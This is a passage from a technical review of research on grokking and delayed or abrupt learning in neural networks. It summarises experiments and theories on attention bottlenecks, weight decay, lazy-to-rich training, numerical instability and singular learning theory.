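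5, 9, 14, 3 → 5, 14, 6, 0

The third output is 6 because 9 + 14 = 23, which is 6 more than 17.

The main network had one layer and one attention head. It received new random numbers at every step, so it could not succeed by memorizing, and its training and test losses were practically the same. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

During the plateau, the network got the first output right but did poorly on the rest, often repeating the same number. Its activations at different output positions also came to point in nearly the same direction, as their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

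Each output depends on only one or two inputs, so Gopalani and Hu could define a simple progress measure:

attention progress = attention to the needed inputs ÷ attention to all tokens

It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training. Much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell, before its sudden drop. Nanda and colleagues could calculate their progress measures only once they knew the finished circuit, but here the task itself determines which inputs matter.

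To test whether attention controlled the timing, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the needed inputs by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and the similarity of its activations peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. Shifting the timing in both directions is more convincing evidence that attention controls it than a single successful replacement.

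They also took finished parts from a trained network, froze them and trained everything else from random weights:

| Finished parts supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention, with the number codes it reads | No significant plateau |
| The neuron layer after attention | Plateau remained |
| The number codes and the output layer | Plateau remained |

The result for attention is informative because not every finished part removed the plateau. The network evidently learned the arithmetic quickly once it had the right two numbers, but being able to do the arithmetic did not help it find them.

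Earlier researchers attributed some plateaus to softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, because it can weaken the learning signal. Gopalani and Hu left softmax out of their main network and still saw a plateau, which grew longer when they added softmax. Softmax may therefore contribute to the delay, but it is not the only cause.

They then looked for the same symptoms in large models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and had them generate eight tokens per answer. Within a few training steps, the similarity of the activations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9, and many answers were just one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the first available checkpoint, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600.

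These observations show that large models go through a similar early state, but Gopalani and Hu did not change attention in these models. The results therefore don't show that slow attention learning prolongs that state in large models, and they are even weaker evidence about jumps much later in pretraining.

### Three parts that need each other

An induction head depends on several operations, so it is a good test of how parts of a network depend on each other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh and colleagues, describes a small two-layer transformer that learned to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labeled characters and a third to label. The labels changed at random between prompts, so the network had to match the third character to one of the first two and copy its label. Its accuracy first stayed at 50%, while it chose between the two labels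 at random, and then rose to almost 100%.

Removing heads after training gave a misleading measure of their importance. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others compensated, yet that head alone could still reach 98%. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads could learn the task on its own, though more slowly than all eight together. The network therefore needs at least one such head, but any of the eight will do.

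They went on to clamp parts of the circuit, which means forcing those activations to their ideal values throughout training. In the network with a single second-layer head, the loss behaved as follows:

| Part supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| A first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
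| That attention and the copying of the previous token | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The whole matching operation, including the first layer | Smooth fall |
| The first layer and copying the label | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three parts that develop together: passing on the previous token, matching the characters and copying the label. The model learns each part smoothly, or nearly so, once the other two are in place.

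To see why, suppose the output is the product *a* × *b* × *c*, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Training then pushes *a* with strength (1 − *abc*) × *bc*. If all three are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If *a* is still 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, the push is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Progress therefore starts slowly and speeds up. Nanda and colleagues had suspected this in grokking but had not tested it by changing one part.

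When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and corrected only the matching operation, label copying still appeared to develop in a jump. When they instead used a clamp to supply the matching operation throughout training, label copying improved smoothly. A sudden rise in a progress measure therefore does not prove that learning the part it measures is inherently sudden.

Adding more kinds of character to the data delayed matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels delayed copying but not matching. In the complete network, either change delayed the jump, so researchers could not have identified the late part from the timing of the jump alone.

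### Blocking a structure in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested more directly whether a structure is necessary, by preventing it from forming in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly around step 20,000, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterward, the model got much better at BLiMP, which tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and where guessing scores 50%.

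Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

total loss = word-prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically connected words

A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. They trained three seeds for each setting and compared the averages at step 100,000. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which they briefly trained each model further:

| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
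|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty, the abrupt rise in grammatical ability disappeared, which links that jump to syntactic attention more firmly than the order of events could. But Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, so the model kept about 70% of its margin over guessing. The penalty may also have done more than remove syntactic attention, because it discouraged the model from using some of the most informative words in the sentence.

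The blocked model's loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than the usual drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned an alternative strategy, using the sentence as a whole and relying less on which words belong together. This strategy seems to compete with syntactic attention, since rewarding syntactic attention throughout training helped early on but led to the worst final loss.

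When the penalty was lifted at step 3,000, syntactic attention developed sooner and the model did slightly better than one trained normally, though the advantage faded with longer training. Keeping the penalty on well past the alternative jump prevented the usual spike in syntactic attention. The worst time to lift it was during that jump. A network's ability to learn one strategy can therefore depend on whether it has already learned another.

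### Why the bottleneck clears when it does

Giving a model a finished part shows that its absence delayed learning, but doesn't explain why training took as long as it did to build that part. Gopalani and Hu do not settle why models are slow to learn attention in their tasks.

A shorter plateau also does not prove that the supplied part was the only obstacle. In the three-factor example, finishing any one factor speeds up the other two. The neuron layer in the moving-window sum is therefore a useful contrast, since it shows that some finished parts make little difference.

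In their study of sparse attention, Zucchet and colleagues propose that learning starts slowly because a network initially spreads its attention evenly. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the one that matters gets only 0.2% of the attention. The rest of the network has to learn from that faint signal before training changes the attention much, and after that, improvements in each help the other. As they expected, longer prompts made the plateau longer. But the exact relationship depended on the task, the network's design and the training algorithm, so a formula from one setting does not predict the timing in another.

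### Slow circuits or limited capacity

Slow attention learning might also produce the mixing-ratio threshold, which Gu and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. Their failing models with 410 million weights guessed among the valid answers, as models do on the plateau before they learn any facts about individuals. Training may have stopped before they left the plateau. This would also explain why removing some biographies helped, since the plateau is shorter when there are fewer people.

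Other results fit this explanation less well. The 44-million-weight model trained only on biographies recalled nearly all the facts after about 25 exposures to each of 83,000 people. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-weight model, trained on a mix that was 80% web text, recalled almost none after about 3,000 exposures. It also needed more exposures at low mixing ratios than at high ones. For the explanation to hold, web text would have to slow the formation of the circuit, perhaps by training the same attention heads for other tasks.

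Evidence on model size also seems to support the capacity explanation. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau's length depended more on the data than on model size, while Gu and colleagues found that larger models learned facts at much lower mixing ratios. But this evidence isn't decisive, because larger models may also form circuits sooner, as the spare heads in Singh and colleagues' network suggest. In the sparse-attention study, Zucchet and colleagues write that it is unclear whether jumps at large scale come from longer training, greater capacity or both.

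Attention patching could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train a model on a mix with a ratio of 0.2, at which it normally fails, and supply attention patterns from a model that has learned to recall biographies. This reference model should have learned about different people, so that its patterns cannot carry the answers. If the model fails because it lacks the circuit for recall, recall should rise. If it fails because its capacity is more useful for web text, or because it forgets each fact before the next exposure, recall should stay low.

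A second test would start training on half of the biographies, then add the rest without changing the ratio. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-weight model learned many of the biographies when it was given only half of them. If the circuit was the only obstacle, the model should keep what it knows and go on to learn the new people. But adding the rest also makes each fact half as common. If capacity is the obstacle, those facts are no longer worth storing, and recall should eventually collapse. Forgetting between exposures could cause a similar collapse, so this test cannot replace the first.

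The patching test needs its own control. Because the reference model computes the attention patterns, the new model could have more capacity left for facts, which could raise recall even if limited capacity was the real obstacle. Researchers could check this by also supplying patterns from a model trained only on web text, which would free about as much capacity without providing a circuit trained on biographies.

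## Mathematical theories of delayed and abrupt learning

Researchers calculate how long training should take to reach a jump by studying models simple enough to solve on paper. The simplest are linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that even linear models can grok.

### Linear models that grok

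Levi and colleagues studied a setup in which a "teacher" with fixed random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" learns to give the same answers. The student only has to move its weights to the teacher's values. They solved the equations for this process and found that the training and test losses both fall smoothly from the start, the test loss more slowly. Each step follows the slope of the training loss, so it barely corrects errors in directions that the training examples hardly cover, but those errors count in full on new examples.

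They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff. Suppose that the training loss after *t* steps is exp(−*t*/100), the test loss is exp(−*t*/1000), the cutoff is 0.01, and all examples in a set have the same error. The training loss falls below the cutoff at step 461 and the test loss at step 4,606. Test accuracy therefore jumps from 0 to 100% more than 4,000 steps after training accuracy does, even though the test loss shrinks by the same 0.1% at every step.

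In the actual model, errors differ between examples, which makes the rise more gradual. Levi and colleagues' formula implies that the test loss has to fall about 170-fold for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 5,100 steps at the rate in the example. The rise looks like a jump mainly on a logarithmic time axis, which researchers commonly use to plot grokking. The linear model therefore explains the delay in learning better than its abruptness.

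The delay depends mostly on how the number of training examples compares with the number of weights. For a student with 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a very strict cutoff, their approximate formula gives:

| Training examples | Delay between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 40 steps |
| 2,000 | About 720 steps |
| 1,111 | About 56,000 steps |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, the data leaves some directions undetermined. A student trained on 500 examples without weight decay keeps half of its initial test loss, however long it trains. The critical dataset size in this model is therefore exactly the number of weights, and extra training does not change it.

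Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, studied the case with fewer examples than weights, and added weight decay. They proved that the student fits its training data early but does poorly on new data for a long time before eventually doing well. The training examples determine one part of its weights, which gradient descent corrects quickly. Only weight decay acts on the rest, so it stays near its random starting values at first. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, this part takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

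In their standard experiment, with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the formula predicts that the test error will stay above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Reducing weight decay to a tenth of its strength makes this period ten times as long but barely changes the time needed to fit the training data. The same relationship appeared in small two-layer networks.

The student's late improvement comes almost entirely from losing its random starting weights. With these settings, a student whose weights were all zero would have a test error of about 0.001, well below the cutoff of 0.01.

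Levi and colleagues analyzed weight decay in their earlier linear study, although Xu and colleagues write that the study left it out. Levi and colleagues found that weight decay helps when there are fewer examples than weights, but that it can keep the test loss from ever falling below a strict cutoff.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict an answer from the answers to similar examples. Their linear case was contrived, with two training examples and starting weights that gave the useful input almost no influence. The Gaussian processes grokked from typical starting values. In both cases, grokking disappeared without the penalty on complexity. Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in small neural networks by adding to every example 10 to 40 random bits that the network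 had to learn to ignore.

Delayed generalization therefore requires neither a neural network nor a new circuit. But a network that learns modular addition builds a circuit, so losing leftover weights can't fully explain delayed generalization in that case.

### From fixed features to learned ones

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and uses to produce its answer. A linear model has fixed features and learns only how much weight to give each one. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network groks when it starts out behaving like a linear model and learns new features only later.

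Early in training, a network can satisfy the approximation

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where *f* is the output for input *x*, *w*₀ are the initial weights, *w* are the current ones, and ∇*f* is the gradient of the output. While this holds, ∇*f* acts as a fixed set of features. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they call training that changes the features rich.

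Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes its training lazier. If the constant is 100, each weight has to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the training data, so the features hardly change. Larger initial weights have a similar effect, because the same change is smaller relative to the starting values. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why earlier researchers found a link between grokking and large initial weights.

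Their main task also explains the role of dataset size. The target is half the square of a single weighted sum of the inputs. A lazy network has to learn the contribution of every pair of inputs, so with 100 inputs it needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 examples, while a network that finds the relevant sum needs on the order of 100. Between these numbers, the network can generalize only by learning features, and it will generalize late if it starts out lazy. With far more data, the training and test losses fall together.

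Kumar and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the test loss still fell long after the training loss. Increasing the output scale lengthened this delay, and reducing the scale enough removed it. Changing the output scale also removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. Because the task and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that starting in the lazy regime can control the delay.

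The theory is less complete than the experiments. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has proved the full sequence, in which a network moving from lazy to rich training fits its training data early, fails on new data for a long time and then succeeds. The lazy-to-rich account also doesn't explain why some networks need weight decay to make that move.

### Grokking without weight decay

Several theories attribute the delay to the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights, and the evidence on timing is good. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, all ten networks grokked at each weight decay tested between 0.1 and 1.0, and the average time to generalize fell from 12,700 steps at 0.1 to 2,100 at 1.0. None grokked at 0.01 or below, but they may have needed more training, since the predicted inverse relationship between weight decay and delay would put their jump beyond step 100,000.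 Only three of ten grokked at a weight decay of 2, and none did at 5.

Kumar and colleagues trained networks that grokked while their weight norm rose, both on their own task and on modular arithmetic. This directly contradicts the idea that grokking requires shrinking weights. Truong and colleagues, who argue that the weight norm plays a causal role, cite a similar result by Golechha on images and film reviews.

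*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) used other penalties, including one on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Networks trained on modular addition with this penalty generalized while the ordinary weight norm rose, and a weaker penalty made them generalize later. So a penalty can control how soon a network generalizes without making the weights smaller overall.

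*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) matched the weight norms of networks and concluded that a change separate from the weight norm precedes generalization, in which the networks' internal activity becomes concentrated in fewer directions. This order alone does not show that the change causes generalization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

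The evidence fits the weaker claim that weight decay is one of several things that can move a network away from its first solution. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training in two phases. The network first reaches the lazy solution quickly. Weight decay then slowly moves it among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one with a small norm. In the solvable model of Gning and Dohmatob, the delay can persist without weight decay, but regularization can change its length or prevent the model from reaching the target test accuracy.

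### When rounding errors stop training

Many networks fail to grok without weight decay, even if it isn't necessary. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that computer arithmetic can cause this failure.

To turn logits into probabilities, softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 16 higher than every other, the terms for the wrong answers are too small to change the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the right answer's logit no longer receives a learning signal. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens when the gap between the logits is about 36.

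Prieto and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when these rounding errors set in. Accuracy rose further with 64-bit arithmetic. When the networks trained on only 40% of the addition table, the errors set in before test accuracy improved. The researchers then replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and the network grokked on the same 40% while its weight norm increased substantially. As a check, they removed the learning signal for the right answers in an ordinary run, which stopped generalization in much the same way.

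The logits grow so large because, once every training answer is right, scaling them all up keeps lowering the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that, from then on, training steps pointed largely in the scaling direction. When they removed that component from each step, the network generalized without the long delay, which shows that scaling the logits can cause the delay. The results with the new softmax show that rounding errors can also prevent grokking altogether.

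This suggests another reason why the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not generalize without weight decay. If rounding errors had cut off the learning signal, a longer run would not have helped. Power and colleagues' division network, which did generalize without weight decay, was trained on half of its table, compared with 30% for Nanda and colleagues, so it may have made enough progress before rounding errors stopped the learning.

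Rounding in the softmax can't be a general cause of grokking, though, because Kumar and colleagues also saw a delay in networks trained on squared error, which involves no softmax. How the inputs are encoded also matters. Each number is usually encoded as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. When Prieto and colleagues used a random 14-digit binary code instead, training and test accuracy rose together.

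### Phase transitions in the exact sense

Some theories give "phase transition" an exact meaning, although many authors use the term for any sharp change. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved two simple models of rule learning in which grokking is a phase transition in the sense used in physics. They derived the probability that a model groks, the distribution of the time it takes to grok, and the exponents that describe its behavior near the threshold.

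Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, defines a transition as a change in which solution is most probable given the data. For large *n*, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

*n* × *L* + λ × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss per example and λ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. In a simple statistical model, λ is half the number of adjustable parameters. It is smaller in neural networks, because many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The more such changes a solution allows, the lower its λ.

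Suppose one solution is simple and another is more accurate, with a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10. The odds between them are e raised to the difference between the two costs:

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's higher loss | Cost of the accurate solution's complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | Simple, by about 19,000 to 1 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | Simple, by about 3 to 1 |
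| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | Accurate, by about 2,700 to 1 |

The preference switches near *n* = 9,100. The formula is smooth, but the odds depend exponentially on the difference, so a modest change in the amount of data reverses them.

In grokking, memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so their losses differ little. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) considers this case, in which the complexity term dominates and more data favors the simpler solution. The preference can switch only if something else favors memorizing when data is scarce. For example, if memorizing had a fixed advantage of 60 and a λ higher by 10, the switch would come at ln *n* = 6, or about 400 examples.

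These statements describe Bayesian preference, which compares all possible settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights and may never reach the preferred solution. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained on the same amount of data could end up with different solutions depending on their starting weights. The formula also doesn't include training time. In a grokking run, *n* stays fixed while accuracy jumps, so a preference that depends on *n* can help explain which solution the network reaches but not why reaching it takes 100,000 steps.

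Researchers could still use the theory to study how a network changes during training, by estimating λ around its current weights. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) investigates how far this approach can predict a jump in small networks and calls measuring λ "extremely non-trivial".

### Escape from a trap

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) offer an explanation in which the path does matter. A network can settle in a metastable state, where every small change increases the loss even though a better solution exists. Like a ball in a shallow hollow halfway up a hill, it needs a strong enough push to get out.

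The push comes from randomness in training. Each step usually estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, and the estimate is noisier when the batch is smaller. A higher learning rate makes each noisy step larger. Borrowing from the physics of heat, Ersoy and Wiesner treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as a temperature, which gives

ln(escape time) = constant + barrier × *c* × batch size ÷ learning rate

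where *c* is a positive constant. The escape time is therefore extremely sensitive to these settings. Suppose a network escapes after 1,000 epochs, and that it would take 10 if there were no barrier. The barrier then multiplies the time by 100. Doubling the batch size squares that factor and raises the escape time to 100,000 epochs, and halving the learning rate would do the same.

They tested the formula on three-layer linear networks with 170 weights and two features to learn. They varied the learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.005, and the logarithm of the escape time stayed close to the predicted straight line (*R*² = 0.991). They kept the batch size at 64, so its predicted effect remains untested. The fitted barrier was about 50 times higher than the lowest barrier they calculated, which they attribute to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

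A larger problem is that Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started the networks in the trap. A network that started with one feature already learned took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, while a network with ordinary random weights learned both in about 10. They also had to reduce the training set to 25 examples to get a clear gap between training and test error. The experiment shows that a trap can produce a long delay and a sudden improvement, but not that ordinary grokking networks fall into one.

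### Two other proposals from 2026

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, compare the region of weight settings that give a low loss on the training set with the region that gives a low loss on the test set. In their view, grokking requires the two regions to overlap only partly. The network first enters the training region and later drifts into the overlap. This explanation comes close to restating that a network can fit its training data without generalizing, but it led to an informative experiment.

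They trained a transformer on half of the sums modulo 97, keeping mirrored sums, such as 5 + 40 and 40 + 5, either both in the training set or both in the test set. The network, settings and number of training examples were the same as in a run that grokked. With the new split, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Some signs that others had linked to grokking still appeared, including sudden spikes in training loss and a weak preference for certain wave frequencies in the network's output.

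Tian and colleagues conclude that the number of examples is an incomplete measure of the information in a training set. A random half of the table contains at least one version of about three-quarters of the mirrored pairs, while their split contains only half of the pairs. The runs may have failed simply because they had too few distinct sums, in which case the result would refine the idea of a critical dataset size rather than contradict it.

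Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, look for the cause of grokking in AdamW, a common training algorithm that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent slopes have been large. A long step can overshoot the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss. If the slope is 30 times the weight's distance from the bottom and the learning rate is 0.1, each step moves the weight three times its distance from the bottom, so it lands twice as far away on the other side.

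They propose that the general solution to modular addition lies in a valley of the loss that is too narrow for AdamW's early steps. As fluctuations in the slopes build up, AdamW shortens its steps, and the network can then settle in the valley. For addition modulo 41, the valley's curvature was 721 times their estimate of the initial limit. But that estimate uses only a small constant in AdamW's formula, so it assumes that the slopes are almost zero, which is unlikely at the start of training.

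Acharya and Dhakal also added random noise, equal in all directions, to plain gradient descent, and this did not produce grokking. However, they ran that test with clocks of 23 and 67 numbers, both outside the range of 29 to 59 in which their AdamW networks had shown the long delay.

### Conflicts and different stages

| Account | Assumed cause of the delay | Distinctive prediction | Test performed | Setting |
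|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear learning (Levi and colleagues) | Test loss falls more slowly than training loss | Delay soars as the number of examples nears the number of weights | Compared calculated curves with training runs | Linear networks with random inputs |
| Leftover weights (Xu and colleagues) | Only weight decay removes part of the starting weights | Delay is inversely proportional to weight decay | Proof, and runs with varied settings | Linear regression and small networks |
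| Late feature learning (Kumar and colleagues) | The network fits its data before it learns features | A smaller output scale removes the delay | Varied the output scale | Polynomials, modular arithmetic, digit images |
| Numerical instability (Prieto and colleagues) | Training inflates the logits until rounding stops it | Grokking needs no weight decay if rounding errors are avoided | Replaced softmax and removed the scaling part of each step | Modular arithmetic, parity, digit images |
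| Singular learning theory (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*) | None, as it ranks solutions | The preferred solution switches at a critical number of examples | Calculated complexity coefficients | Shallow networks with squared activations |
| Noise-driven escape (Ersoy and Wiesner) | A barrier holds the network in a worse solution | Log of the escape time rises linearly with batch size ÷ learning rate | Varied only the learning rate | Linear networks placed in a trap |
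| Misaligned regions (Tian and colleagues) | Weights that fit the training set can fail the test set | A different split of the same size can remove grokking | Kept mirrored sums together | Transformer, addition modulo 97 |
| Narrow valley (Acharya and Dhakal) | AdamW's steps are too long for the general solution | Delay depends on AdamW's stabilizing constant | Varied that constant and the clock size | Small network, modular addition |

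Several of these accounts are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Late feature learning explains why the network first finds a poor solution. Inflated logits can explain why it then stays there, and weight decay can set how quickly it leaves. The efficiency of memorizing and generalizing circuits helps explain which solution the network ends up with, and singular learning theory may also help explain this.

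Evidence from other networks conflicts with the noise and AdamW accounts as general explanations of grokking. Nanda and colleagues used every training example at every step, as did Prieto and colleagues, so there was no noise from small batches, yet their networks still grokked. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with plain gradient descent, so AdamW's changing step size can't be necessary either.

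The accounts also differ on weight decay. In most of them, stronger weight decay shortens the delay, but in Ersoy and Wiesner's formula it raises the barrier and should lengthen the delay. The results of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* fit the majority view for weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0. At 2, however, the three networks that grokked took about 44,000 steps on average, roughly 20 times as long as at 1.0. Strong weight decay might create a trap of the kind Ersoy and Wiesner describe, or it might just make the general solution hard to maintain. Repeating those runs with several batch sizes would help distinguish between these explanations.

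Another apparent conflict may come from different ways of measuring the loss surface around a solution. Singular learning theory favors solutions that tolerate many changes to the weights, while Acharya and Dhakal find the general solution in an unusually narrow valley. But they measure only the most sharply curved direction. A valley can be very narrow in that direction and flat in hundreds of others, so both descriptions could be true of the same network.

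### Whether grokking needs its own theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that such disputes are worth settling for their own sake. They argue that grokking rarely appears in practical training, so an explanation that applies only to grokking is of little use. They want researchers to use grokking as a test case for broader theories of how networks learn.

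To show how easy it is to produce a narrow explanation, they invented one. They rounded a network's weights, counted how many were prime numbers, and found that the count tracked the late rise in test accuracy, though nobody would conclude that prime numbers cause generalization. They argue that almost any process in a network that changes at the right time can look like an explanation if researchers judge it only on the curves it was designed to fit.

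*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) calls for similar caution. It reports that the way disturbances spread through a network's gradients changes when the network suddenly learns. The main experiments use a task with only four possible inputs, all in the training set, so they contain no delayed generalization. Wang cites a companion study that found the same change in modular addition, but this evidence also concerns only timing.

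Jeffares and van der Schaar also criticize demonstrations of grokking on images and text. They write that researchers delayed generalization in these demonstrations by greatly enlarging the initial weights, and that known studies without this step report ordinary generalization. Zhu and colleagues, for example, multiplied the initial weights by ten to get a delay on film reviews. Enlarging the weights works because it makes the network lazy, as the work of Kumar and colleagues explains. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for solving simplified linear networks first, therefore describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

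This criticism is convincing about how common grokking is, but it is weaker as an objection to the experiments, because exaggerating a suspected cause is a normal way to test it. If larger initial weights lengthen the delay and smaller ones remove it, that is evidence about what controls the delay, even if nobody would choose those settings in practice.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections to their position. The first is that curiosity is reason enough to do research. They reply that most researchers in the field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already look for broader lessons. They reply that this is not true of many papers. The third is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful. They reply that researchers can still do better than chance.

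Their reply to the last objection is the least convincing, partly because of an example they praise. Prieto and colleagues asked why certain small networks do not grok without weight decay, and in answering this they found a fault in the standard way of computing probabilities. That finding would have been hard to predict from such a narrow question.

Their argument also applies less well to abrupt learning without a gap between training and test performance. Induction heads form abruptly in ordinary language models, and the plateau before factual recall appeared under a wide range of settings. Neither required enlarged initial weights. A theory of why interdependent parts of a network improve slowly and then quickly would apply to these cases as well as grokking.
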